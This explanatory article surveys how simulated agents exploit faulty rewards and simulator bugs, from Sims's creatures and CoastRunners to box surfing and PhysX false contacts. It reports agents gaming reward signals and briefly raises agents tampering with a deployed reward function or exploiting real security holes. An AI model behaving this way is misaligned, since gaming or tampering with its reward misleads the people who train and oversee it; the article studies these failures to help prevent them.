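# How agents trained in simulation exploit flaws in the simulator and in the reward

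## Reward and simulated world as two separate specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, and training changes its behaviour to raise the score. Much of the trial and error happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the world where the agent will later work. Engineers train walking robots, racing drones and robot hands this way. Researchers in evolutionary computation, an older field, breed simulated creatures and controllers in a similar loop of variation and selection.

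People write both the reward function and the simulator, and an agent can exploit the errors in either. *Reward hacking* means raising the score in a way the designer does not want. *Simulator exploitation* means raising the score in simulation through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Both appear on a training curve only as a rising score, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

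### The training loop

When a four-legged robot learns to walk in simulation, the simulation holds a *state* at each moment, which consists of the joint angles, the speed and position of the body, and the shape of the ground. The agent picks an *action*, such as a torque for each motor. The *transition model* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. A *reward function*, which is a formula or a short program, then scores the step, perhaps with a point for every centimetre of forward travel and a deduction for a fall. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. One run of a policy through the environment is a *rollout*, and its length is the *horizon*. The sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later ones discounted, is the *return*.

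The physical world determines what happens after a real robot acts, and a simulator approximates this transition model. In a *physics engine*, such as MuJoCo or PhysX, programmers write the rules of motion and contact by hand. A *learned simulator*, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next.

Engineers accept the approximation because simulation is fast, cheap and safe. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey noted in *Noise and The Reality Gap* that, in two of the earliest papers on evolving robot controllers, researchers already expected to work largely in simulation because evaluating every candidate on a real robot took too long. The advantage has grown since. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from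 Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times for one of them, Isaac Gym, over pipelines that simulate on a central processor, enough to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot in minutes. On hardware, each episode takes up robot time and an operator's attention, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. Half-trained policies also damage machines. In a simulator, engineers can stage a dangerous situation as often as they like.

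The return depends on the reward and on the transition model, and a little notation shows how. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, writes the value of a policy π, meaning its expected return, as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over every state s and every action a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is a visit count: how often, on average, the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The designer's wishes enter through R. The transition model enters through F, because where a robot ends up depends on what its earlier actions did.

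Suppose a state is worth 2 points and a simulated robot reaches it fifty times in one run. Without discounting, the state adds 100 points to the return. If the designer never meant the state to earn anything, the reward R is wrong. If a real robot would reach it only twice, the simulated world F is wrong, and the state should have added only 4 points. The designer can't tell from the 100 points alone which of the two is wrong.

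The same paper defines the two problems in parallel. For reward hacking, it holds the world fixed and compares two rewards, such as the *proxy reward* used in training and the *true reward*, which would express what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For *model exploitation*, the usual name for simulator exploitation when the simulator is learned, the paper holds the reward fixed and compares two transition models in the same way. Either kind of reversal is a *value inversion*.

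### A test with two questions

These definitions presuppose that somebody can write down the true reward and the true transition model. For a real robot nobody can. For a particular behaviour that turns up in simulation, though, two rougher questions do most of the work:

- *Intent.* Would the designer be content if the simulated events happened in reality? If not, the reward is at fault.
- *Fidelity.* Would reality follow the simulation? If not, the simulator is at fault.

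*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting the same point-giving blocks instead of finishing the race. A real boat can circle like this, but no race organiser would want it to, so the reward is at fault. In a case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a numerical overflow turned the enormous force of an aircraft brake into zero and earned a perfect score. Anyone would be content with a landing that put no strain on plane or pilot, but no real landing would go that way, so the simulator is at fault. Whether an outcome is what the designers intended has to be judged by the events the simulation shows, here a gentle stop, and not by the command for enormous force that produced them.

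Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker, from the 2019 video *AI Learns to Walk*, that exploited flaws in both the simulator and the reward. The figure, a rough human shape built of blocks, was meant to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead. Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, let one leg clip into the other, and the overlap produced phantom forces that pushed the body along. Real legs are solid, so a real robot could not move this way. Even if one could slide across the floor on its side with its legs locked, it would not satisfy someone who wanted it to walk.

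Fixing one of these faults would not fix the other. If the reward is based on distance covered, as is common in such tasks, the agent could still earn it by crawling or tumbling even with correct contact physics. And if only the reward were changed, so that it required an upright body, some upright gait could still exploit the phantom forces.

A behaviour can also pass both tests and still surprise its designers. Lehman and colleagues report a simulated six-legged robot whose designers asked for the fastest gait at every possible level of foot contact, including none, which they thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution to the problem as set.

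Others have made much the same division. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes of evolution going wrong into "misspecified fitness functions" (a fitness function is evolutionary computation's counterpart of the return) and "unintended debugging", where the search finds a bug in the simulation or the hardware. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that covers modern machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, though they warn that their categories overlap.

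*Physical AI* gives a practical reason for the split: flaws in the dynamics and flaws in the objective need different repairs. When engineers suspect the dynamics, it advises them to replay identical commands in simulation and on the robot and compare the responses. They can then fix the problem with better measurements, a better model, or training under varied physics. When they suspect the objective, they should check simulated successes against physical outcomes and redefine success. Its example of a faulty objective is a program that counts an insertion as done once the part reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

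Some flaws are hard to assign to just the reward or just the simulated world. Lehman and colleagues recount a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that used a physicists' energy model as its fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at a single point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the programmers asked why the physics model had not handled that case. Lehman and colleagues classify the problem as a misspecified fitness function, but it can also fairly be seen as inaccurate physics, because the fitness function was itself a model of nature.

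Robotics has milder cases of this overlap between reward and simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that rewards in simulation may use data that no real robot can obtain, such as exact collisions. An error in the contact code then corrupts the reward directly, as well as the motion.

### Simulator bugs as failures of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the sliding walker's behavior to "a failure of abstraction", a problem that underlies the bug in the physics engine. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that people who deploy agents in the real world needn't care about simulator bugs because the real world has none. Whoever set the walking task assumed that simulated legs would behave like solid ones. The assumption was false, and probably nobody thought to write it down or check it.

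Designers of real systems rely on similar assumptions. In the essay's example, the designers of a program that optimises road traffic might assume that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one. As tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail, designers make more of these unstated assumptions. This is why Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the *task specification*.

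The traffic program is hypothetical, so the argument rests on analogy. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar real case that involved no simulator. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures of that laboratory. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. The evolved design depended on some subtle electromagnetic coupling between those parts and the rest of the chip. The abstraction that failed here was the circuit diagram, which would show those parts as doing nothing.

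The walker's slide fails the fidelity question, so it would stop working as soon as real legs replaced simulated ones. But exploiting a security hole would still work in a real traffic network, just as Thompson's circuit worked on a real chip, at least in the room where it evolved. A designer can therefore make the same unexamined assumption outside a simulator, and because the trick would still work there, only the question about intent can catch the problem. If anything, this makes the argument stronger than DeepMind presented it.

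They also assume that nothing the agent does can alter the task specification. This holds in a sandboxed simulator but can fail outside one, because a deployed reward function sits on a computer that a capable agent might gain access to.

### When the program is the place of use

Some programs do not simulate anything else. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million points, against a previous record of around 24,000. No real Q\*bert exists outside the program in which those points would fail to appear, so the game cannot be an inaccurate simulation. Whether the result counts as a flaw depends only on what somebody wanted to happen.

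Whether a loophole matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn from the game. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to benchmark learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. The benchmark tests whether the algorithm can maximise the objective it is given, and finding a loophole is, if anything, a good sign. A researcher who wanted to know whether the agent could play Q\*bert as its makers intended would have to discard a score earned through a loophole.

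The developers' intent was clearer in NERO, a game in which players train robot fighters. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb vertical walls, so they ignored the obstacles that players had set up to teach them navigation. The developers fixed the bug in the simulated world and left the reward unchanged, which is often the easier repair. They considered the wiggle a fault because of how they wanted the game to work, rather than how real robots and walls behave.

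Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* calls this situation "sim=real" and extends it to e-mail, banking and recommendation systems. The essay argues that exploits are to be expected there because computers respond far faster than physical machinery and the agent learns in the same system where its actions have real effects. However, if a test copy of a banking system differs from the live system, the copy is a simulator again, and how closely it matches the live system becomes a question again.

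### Exploitation and ordinary transfer failure

Many policies do well in simulation without exploiting any flaw, then do badly on a robot because the simulator left something out. Jakobi and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning of "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real ones, because sensing and actuation differ. Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of such differences. For example, a real camera has lens distortion that the simulated one lacked, and messages arrive late or get lost. The battery voltage drops under load, and the motors deliver less torque than the policy commands.

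When a policy exploits an error, the error supplies part of the return, so training moves the policy towards it. The resulting behaviour often looks wrong in the simulation, such as one leg passing through another, whereas an ordinary transfer failure looks fine until the policy runs on the robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a debugging table that gives the symptom of a simulator bug roughly as the policy discovering impossible behaviour, and lists reward hacking separately.

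The line between encountering an omission in the simulator and exploiting it is not sharp. A policy that accelerates hard at the limit of its motors because the simulated battery's voltage never sags has encountered an omission, and arguably exploited it too. The formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not separate the two cases. It counts any reversal in the ranking of two policies, whether a phantom force or a missing delay caused it.

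The terminology is blurred partly because it developed piecemeal. "Reality gap", which goes back at least to a 1995 paper by Jakobi and colleagues, commonly means the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the real world, whatever the cause. Aljalbout and colleagues use it for the difference between the two environments, and call the difference in a policy's return the "performance gap". "Model bias", the systematic error that a policy inherits from an inaccurate model, came into reinforcement learning from control theory and was in use by the early 2010s. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Jeff Schneider wrote of exploiting in this context in a 1996 paper, but the phrase "model exploitation" took hold only after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

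In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) treat "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon. They measure it by the largest absolute difference, over all policies of interest, between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the world. That is a sensible target for someone building a simulator, but it covers more than exploitation, because it also counts the gap when a policy does better in the world than in the simulator and so hasn't exploited anything.

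Their main analysis also holds the reward fixed, so the measure cannot detect a faulty reward. If a boat circles for points in simulation and does so just as well on a real lake, the gap between its simulated and real performance is zero.

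## Errors in hand-written physics engines and games

A physics engine advances a simulation in short time steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. At each step it detects bodies that touch or overlap, calculates the forces needed to keep them apart and hold their joints together, and uses those forces to update every speed and position. Each stage is approximate, and agents have gained speed, height or points from errors in all of them. Games also have errors in the code for their rules.

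### Integration error

Updating speeds and positions from forces is called integration. The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats the speed and acceleration at the start of a time step as constant throughout the step. Both actually change during the step, so each update is slightly off. These errors add energy to a body that swings back and forth.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how fast this goes wrong. Let x be its position, v its speed and ω its angular frequency, where ω = 10 per second means about 1.6 full swings a second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. With a step of length h, explicit Euler computes

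x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

For a mass of one unit the energy E is ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. Substituting the new values gives

E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = E × (1 + (ωh)²)

because the terms in x·v cancel. The factor is greater than 1 wherever the weight happens to be in its swing, so the energy grows at every step. Take h = 0.01 s, which makes a hundred steps a second. A slow sway at ω = 2 gains 4% in a second, and nobody watching would notice. At ω = 10 the energy grows about 2.7-fold in a second, and at ω = 20 about 50-fold.

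In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks driving the joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sims, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but made larger errors when parts moved faster. When Sims selected creatures for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Selection favored this because a mutant that twitched a little faster also swam a little faster, and so left more offspring.

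At ω = 20, halving the step h cuts the growth over one second from 50-fold to about 7-fold but doubles the computation. A better method usually fixes the problem with less computation. For the spring, updating the speed first and then moving the weight with the new speed stops the steady growth without extra computation. Sims's finished system used a more elaborate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step to match.

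Using a commercial engine did not remove the problem. In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with the commercial engine MathEngine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Their paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, reports that some creatures still evolved movements that involved forces too great for the engine to resolve at that step. Errors built up until the body parts flew apart in random directions. Taylor and Massey began counting the engine's runtime warnings and aborting any creature that caused too many, and they also checked for implausibly high speeds. From later work with other engines, they concluded that all of them were unstable in some situations and that an evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into those situations.

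### Contact correction

Physics engines advance time in discrete steps, so solid bodies can end up overlapping. A foot can be just above the floor at one step and a few millimetres below it at the next, and the engine then has to push it out. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes the overlap over several steps. PhysX treats contact as hard and separates the bodies within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this contrast and also mentions Rigid IPC, a research simulator that, unlike MuJoCo and PhysX, guarantees that no step ends with two bodies intersecting.

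A physics engine can add energy to a simulation when it corrects an overlap between two objects. If a foot passes into the floor between two time steps, it meets no resistance as it enters, but the engine then pushes it out. An agent that can make this happen repeatedly, in a useful direction, can use the added energy to move.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a plain bug in the code for detecting and resolving collisions. By knocking together the corners of two of their own body parts in a certain way, they triggered an error that threw them into the air. After Sims patched this and the swimming exploit, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that broke no laws of physics. (Some of Sims's land creatures grew tall and simply fell over instead of walking, but this was a fault of the reward.)

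Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a subtler flaw when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Robots evolved that had only a handful of cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision, and the upward push that followed made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

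The step length mattered so much because a cell can sink further into the ground during a longer step before the engine pushes back. A cell moving down at 1 m/s travels 1 mm in a one-millisecond step and 10 mm in a ten-millisecond step. If the engine pushes back like a spring, whose stored energy grows with the square of the depth, the deeper cell gets roughly a hundred times as much energy. Evolution could make the physics less accurate because it changed the body shape, and the step length depended on the body. A policy that controls a fixed robot at a fixed step cannot do this. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the step calculation.

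### Numbers too large to store

Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of memory. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values up to 65,535, and adding one more brings it back to 0. Programs evolved in Robert Feldt's 1997 simulation of an aircraft brake exploited this kind of overflow. They were meant to control the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, so that a landing plane hooked to the cable would stop smoothly on a carrier deck. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced almost perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

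Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The overflow occurred in calculating the force when the plane's hook caught the cable. It produced a force of zero, which earned a perfect score because the score depended on mechanical stress. Feldt then argued that engineers could deliberately use evolution to find software bugs. Lehman and colleagues note that later researchers counted his work among the early examples of a field called search-based software engineering.

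An overflow also ended the runs of a much more recent agent, though the agent gained nothing from it. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to choose settings that experts had previously tuned by hand for a learning algorithm called PETS, such as its learning rate and how far ahead it plans. One test task was HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo benchmark that rewards a simulated body for running to the right as fast as possible. Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel instead, which was much faster than running, and the best settings improved on the hand-tuned returns about tenfold. Some runs got so fast that MuJoCo failed with an overflow error. A blog post by some of the same researchers, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert,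 Zhang and colleagues, 2021), reproduces a typical MuJoCo warning of an infinite or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into the simulated run.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the cartwheeling to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment that lets forward speed grow without limit. The unlimited speed is a flaw in the simulator, since no real machine could keep accelerating like this. But the reward is also partly responsible, because a cartwheel is physically possible and a reward for speed alone doesn't favor running over it.

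Lambert and colleagues point out that researchers had used MuJoCo for years, and that the best algorithms seemed close to the limit of realistic behaviour. The flaw had been there the whole time, but only a better-tuned agent reached it. Some versions of the search could still miss it. One variant, which sent agents back to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped, mostly produced good runners that scored around 10,000, compared with roughly 50,000 for the best cartwheelers. This was because an agent has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and the variant quickly replaced agents that fell.

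### Bugs in game code

NERO's robots climbed walls with a wiggle that exploited a bug in Torque, the game's engine. The robots evolved while the game was running, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the wiggle appeared consistently.

The Q\*bert exploit was much less reliable. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms, and completing the first level normally leads to the second. After the agent made a particular sequence of moves, the game did not advance, and the agent kept earning points while moving apparently at random. The on-screen counter can show no more than 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly as the score approached a million. The agent stopped scoring only when the run reached its maximum length. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

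In the Freiburg team's own paper, *Back to Basics* (2018), the network that had found the bug averaged a less dramatic 263,242 after five hours of training, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The network's 30 test runs began from slightly different conditions, and 22 of them failed to trigger the bug and ended with a low score. The paper lists two other scores for the same algorithm after the same training time, about 16,700 and 5,100, both unremarkable. An exploit can therefore depend on a precise sequence of moves that a small disturbance ruins, so a few test runs could easily miss it.

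The same algorithm found another Q\*bert bug, which players already knew about. The agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and collected the points for the kill. The game did not count the agent's own fall as a lost life, so the agent could repeat this until time ran out.

Agents sometimes exploit flaws in opposing programs. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry, a neural network that could choose squares at almost any distance, evolved to open with a move very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

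### Forces without a reaction

A layer of code usually sits between the agent and the physics engine and translates the agent's chosen action into forces. This layer can break the laws of physics even when the engine works as designed. The clearest example comes from a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in MuJoCo, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents, hiders and seekers, play in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders score a point when all of them are out of sight and lose one when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' score is the reverse. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no direct reward for doing so.

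After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. By 380 million, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy.

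Each agent is a sphere that moves by applying a force to itself, which stands in for pushing off the ground. The environment applied this force even when the agent was on top of a box, with no opposite force on the box. The agent could therefore ride the box by grabbing it and pushing itself forward. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because their feet push the crate back as hard as their hands pull it forward.

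The hiders responded to box surfing by locking every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of the six emergent strategies that are the paper's main result. In their discussion, they also list it among the small inaccuracies that the agents were "very skilled at exploiting". Both descriptions are fair, since whether it counts as ingenuity or a bug depends on whether anyone meant the arena to obey real mechanics.

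Other exploits in the same project did involve contact physics. According to a summary by Packt Hub, a technology news site, hiders abused the contact model to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

### What the anecdotes leave out

These cases don't show how often agents exploit simulators. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Nobody recorded how many experiments ran without an exploit. OpenAI writes that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to use an environment or its physics engine, but gives no count.

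The selection could bias an estimate in either direction. A creature that leaps like a grasshopper makes a good story, so people remember it and send it in. But a walking policy that gets 5% of its speed from a contact error looks like a good policy, and probably nobody checks it. The stories do show that exploitation happens in several unrelated engines, with both evolution and reinforcement learning, and most of them identify the mechanism.

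Simulator errors can also hold an agent back. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm when a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution then took five times as long, but the arm still reached its targets by swinging its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

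### False contacts in PhysX

Physics-engine errors can also hurt a policy. Researchers compare robot policies by their success rates on simulated benchmarks. In the most thorough measurement of a physics-engine error, Zhou and colleagues examined more than 10,000 episodes on five of these benchmarks and found that the simulator caused many of the recorded failures.

In one episode of the RoboTwin benchmark, a policy named LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and RoboTwin recorded a failure. The ejection took less time than the gap between camera frames, so anyone watching the recording would see the can fly out for no visible reason.

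Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a benchmark and records the state of the simulation at every physics step. It flags what they call *contact artefacts*, in which an object starts to move at a contact faster than the robot or gravity could make it move. Roughly, the object must gain at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step, travel at least 4 cm, and move more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall from the same height would allow. SimuGuard can also replay an episode bit for bit, and run it again with one simulator setting changed. If the outcome differs, that setting is responsible.

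When the can was ejected, PhysX reported that it was deep inside the basket's wall. The median reported overlap was 21.5 mm across 99 such events in this task. But in the 35 episodes that the team traced in detail, the supposedly overlapping pieces of geometry were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so the overlap did not exist. PhysX removed it anyway, within the step. Moving a can 21.5 mm in 4 ms implies a speed of 0.0215 / 0.004 ≈ 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s.

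The cause was a single constant. To measure the distance between two convex shapes, PhysX uses a standard algorithm, GJK, which closes in on the nearest points through a series of simpler figures, including triangles. A triangle with almost no area is useless for this, so the code discards it. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discarded a triangle with corners a, b and c whenever

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

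with lengths in metres. The quantity inside the bars is twice the triangle's area. The limit takes no account of the size of the objects, and it rejects even a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm, which is about the scale of the pieces in a thin basket wall. After such a rejection the algorithm stopped early and returned points that were not the closest. Later code then chose the wrong face of one of the pieces and reported the gap plus the thickness of that piece as a depth.

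Version 5.4.0 of PhysX lowered the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, and the two sides would have to be about a third of a millimetre long to reach it. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions to the contact code outside the simulator. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they tried under the old limit but none under the new one, which left four genuine contacts unchanged.

They also tested how the engines handle real overlaps. They put the can in the basket at 300 poses with no robot present, nearly all of them overlapping the basket, and ran PhysX and MuJoCo with the same shapes, masses and step. They counted a can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and ended up at least 4 cm away.

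| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Time to remove overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
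| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

More solver iterations made the ejection faster, though they might be expected to improve accuracy. A heavier can flew out nearly as often, so randomising the can's mass in training would leave this error in every copy of the simulator. MuJoCo's good result depended heavily on its default contact stiffness, since stiffer contact raised the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%. Bullet, a third engine, pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default and at 10 m/s with its error correction turned up.

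The smaller threshold fixes only the false contacts. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX let them overlap by 32 mm before it separated them. The light cube flew off at 63 m/s, almost five times the speed that any fall in that scene could produce. The smaller threshold made no difference because this overlap was real.

### What the false contacts did to the scores

Most of the failures with an artefact occurred in five RoboTwin tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. Because the benchmark scores a policy only on scenes where the demonstration succeeds, the error also affected which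 scenes counted.

To test whether artefacts had caused the failures in which they appeared, Zhou and colleagues replayed the same recorded actions but, for 0.3 seconds around the artefact, limited how fast PhysX could separate the ejected object. Of the 40 failures with an artefact, 21 became successes. Another 19 episodes with an artefact had originally succeeded, often because the can happened to land back in the basket, and 10 of these became failures. The same limit changed none of the 133 artefact-free control episodes.

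Repairing the engine with the smaller threshold raised LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes, and reduced the number of episodes with an artefact from 12 to zero. A hundred episodes is a small sample, but a second policy, HyVLA, also improved, from 269 successes to 290 in 300 episodes. On 39 other tasks, the repair made no real difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, compared with 721 before.

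If nobody can repair the engine, a benchmark has to decide what to do with the affected episodes. Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of scoring them, each of which rests on a different assumption:

| Score on the five tasks | What it assumes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay with the brief limit | The policy would still have chosen the recorded actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
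| Drop the affected episodes | They were no harder than the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes with the limit always on | The limit disturbs nothing else | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The ranking of the policies depends on which score is used. Keeping the limit on throughout is the hardest choice to defend because it changes the task. On one of the five tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50% with the limit on. Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay, but it probably still understates what the policy can do. The actions recorded after an ejection were a response to a can that had flown away, and the replay repeats them even though the can is now in the basket. The 98% score in the repaired engine also suggests that the replay score is too low.

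The team also compared five policies on a real two-armed robot. The original engine ranked HyVLA first, but it came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine's ranking nearly matched the real one, and the rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This is encouraging but fragile, because the top four policies in the repaired engine were within four successes of each other out of 100. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of a further 200 episodes in that engine, which would put it level with the leaders.

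In all of these cases the error worked against the policies, and nobody has shown a policy exploiting it. Zhou and colleagues tested policies that had already finished training, so a can that bounces out and lands back in the basket does so by luck. A policy could plausibly exploit the error in a different task. If it were trained in the faulty engine and rewarded for sending the can as far as possible, it might learn to press the can against a thin wall.

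The other benchmarks had milder problems. On the two that run on MuJoCo, SimuGuard flagged 2 of 400 episodes and 5 of 300, all with speeds below 1.6 m/s. In one of these, LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes have objects sunk into the floor or table by up to 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushes them out before the policy acts, and the scores hardly change. On RoboLab, which runs on PhysX, some objects stuck to a gripper that had already opened. RoboDojo, also on PhysX, produced false contacts that the smaller threshold cannot fix, because they arise in separate GPU code. When people checked a sample of SimuGuard's flags on RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third were real artefacts, so the corrected scores for these two benchmarks depend on human review.

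## Faulty rewards in simulated training

A policy can fail even when the simulator's physics is correct, because the reward, such as points for progress around a course, usually stands in for something harder to measure.

### Points, speed and height

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points directly for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on this score, expecting a high-scoring agent to finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

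The faulty reward and the layout of the course both contributed to the circling. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon, and they conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment. They report a similar case from StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some of the shields regenerate, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

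Designers give points along the way because an agent that scores only at the finish may never get there to learn from it. They call this *reward shaping*, and it has a safe form, known as potential-based. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state s, for instance the boat's distance along the course, and pays the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Ignoring the discount, a boat that goes 50 metres forward and then circles back gains 50 points and loses 50, so extra laps add nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues point out in the DeepMind essay, shaping rewards of other kinds can change which policy is best. The CoastRunners targets paid out afresh on every lap.

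Karl Sims scored simulated land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and some exploited this reward by growing tall and falling over. A rigid tower that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre tower would cover 5 metres and average 0.5 m/s without moving a joint. A 20-metre tower would average 1 m/s. Some creatures added a somersault to go further. According to Lehman and colleagues, the remedy was to let each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

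Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures to jump, found a second loophole after closing the first. The original score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally one grew into a tall tower and scored well without moving. Krcah switched to measuring how far the block that started out lowest rose above the ground. By this measure, some of the new creatures jumped nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

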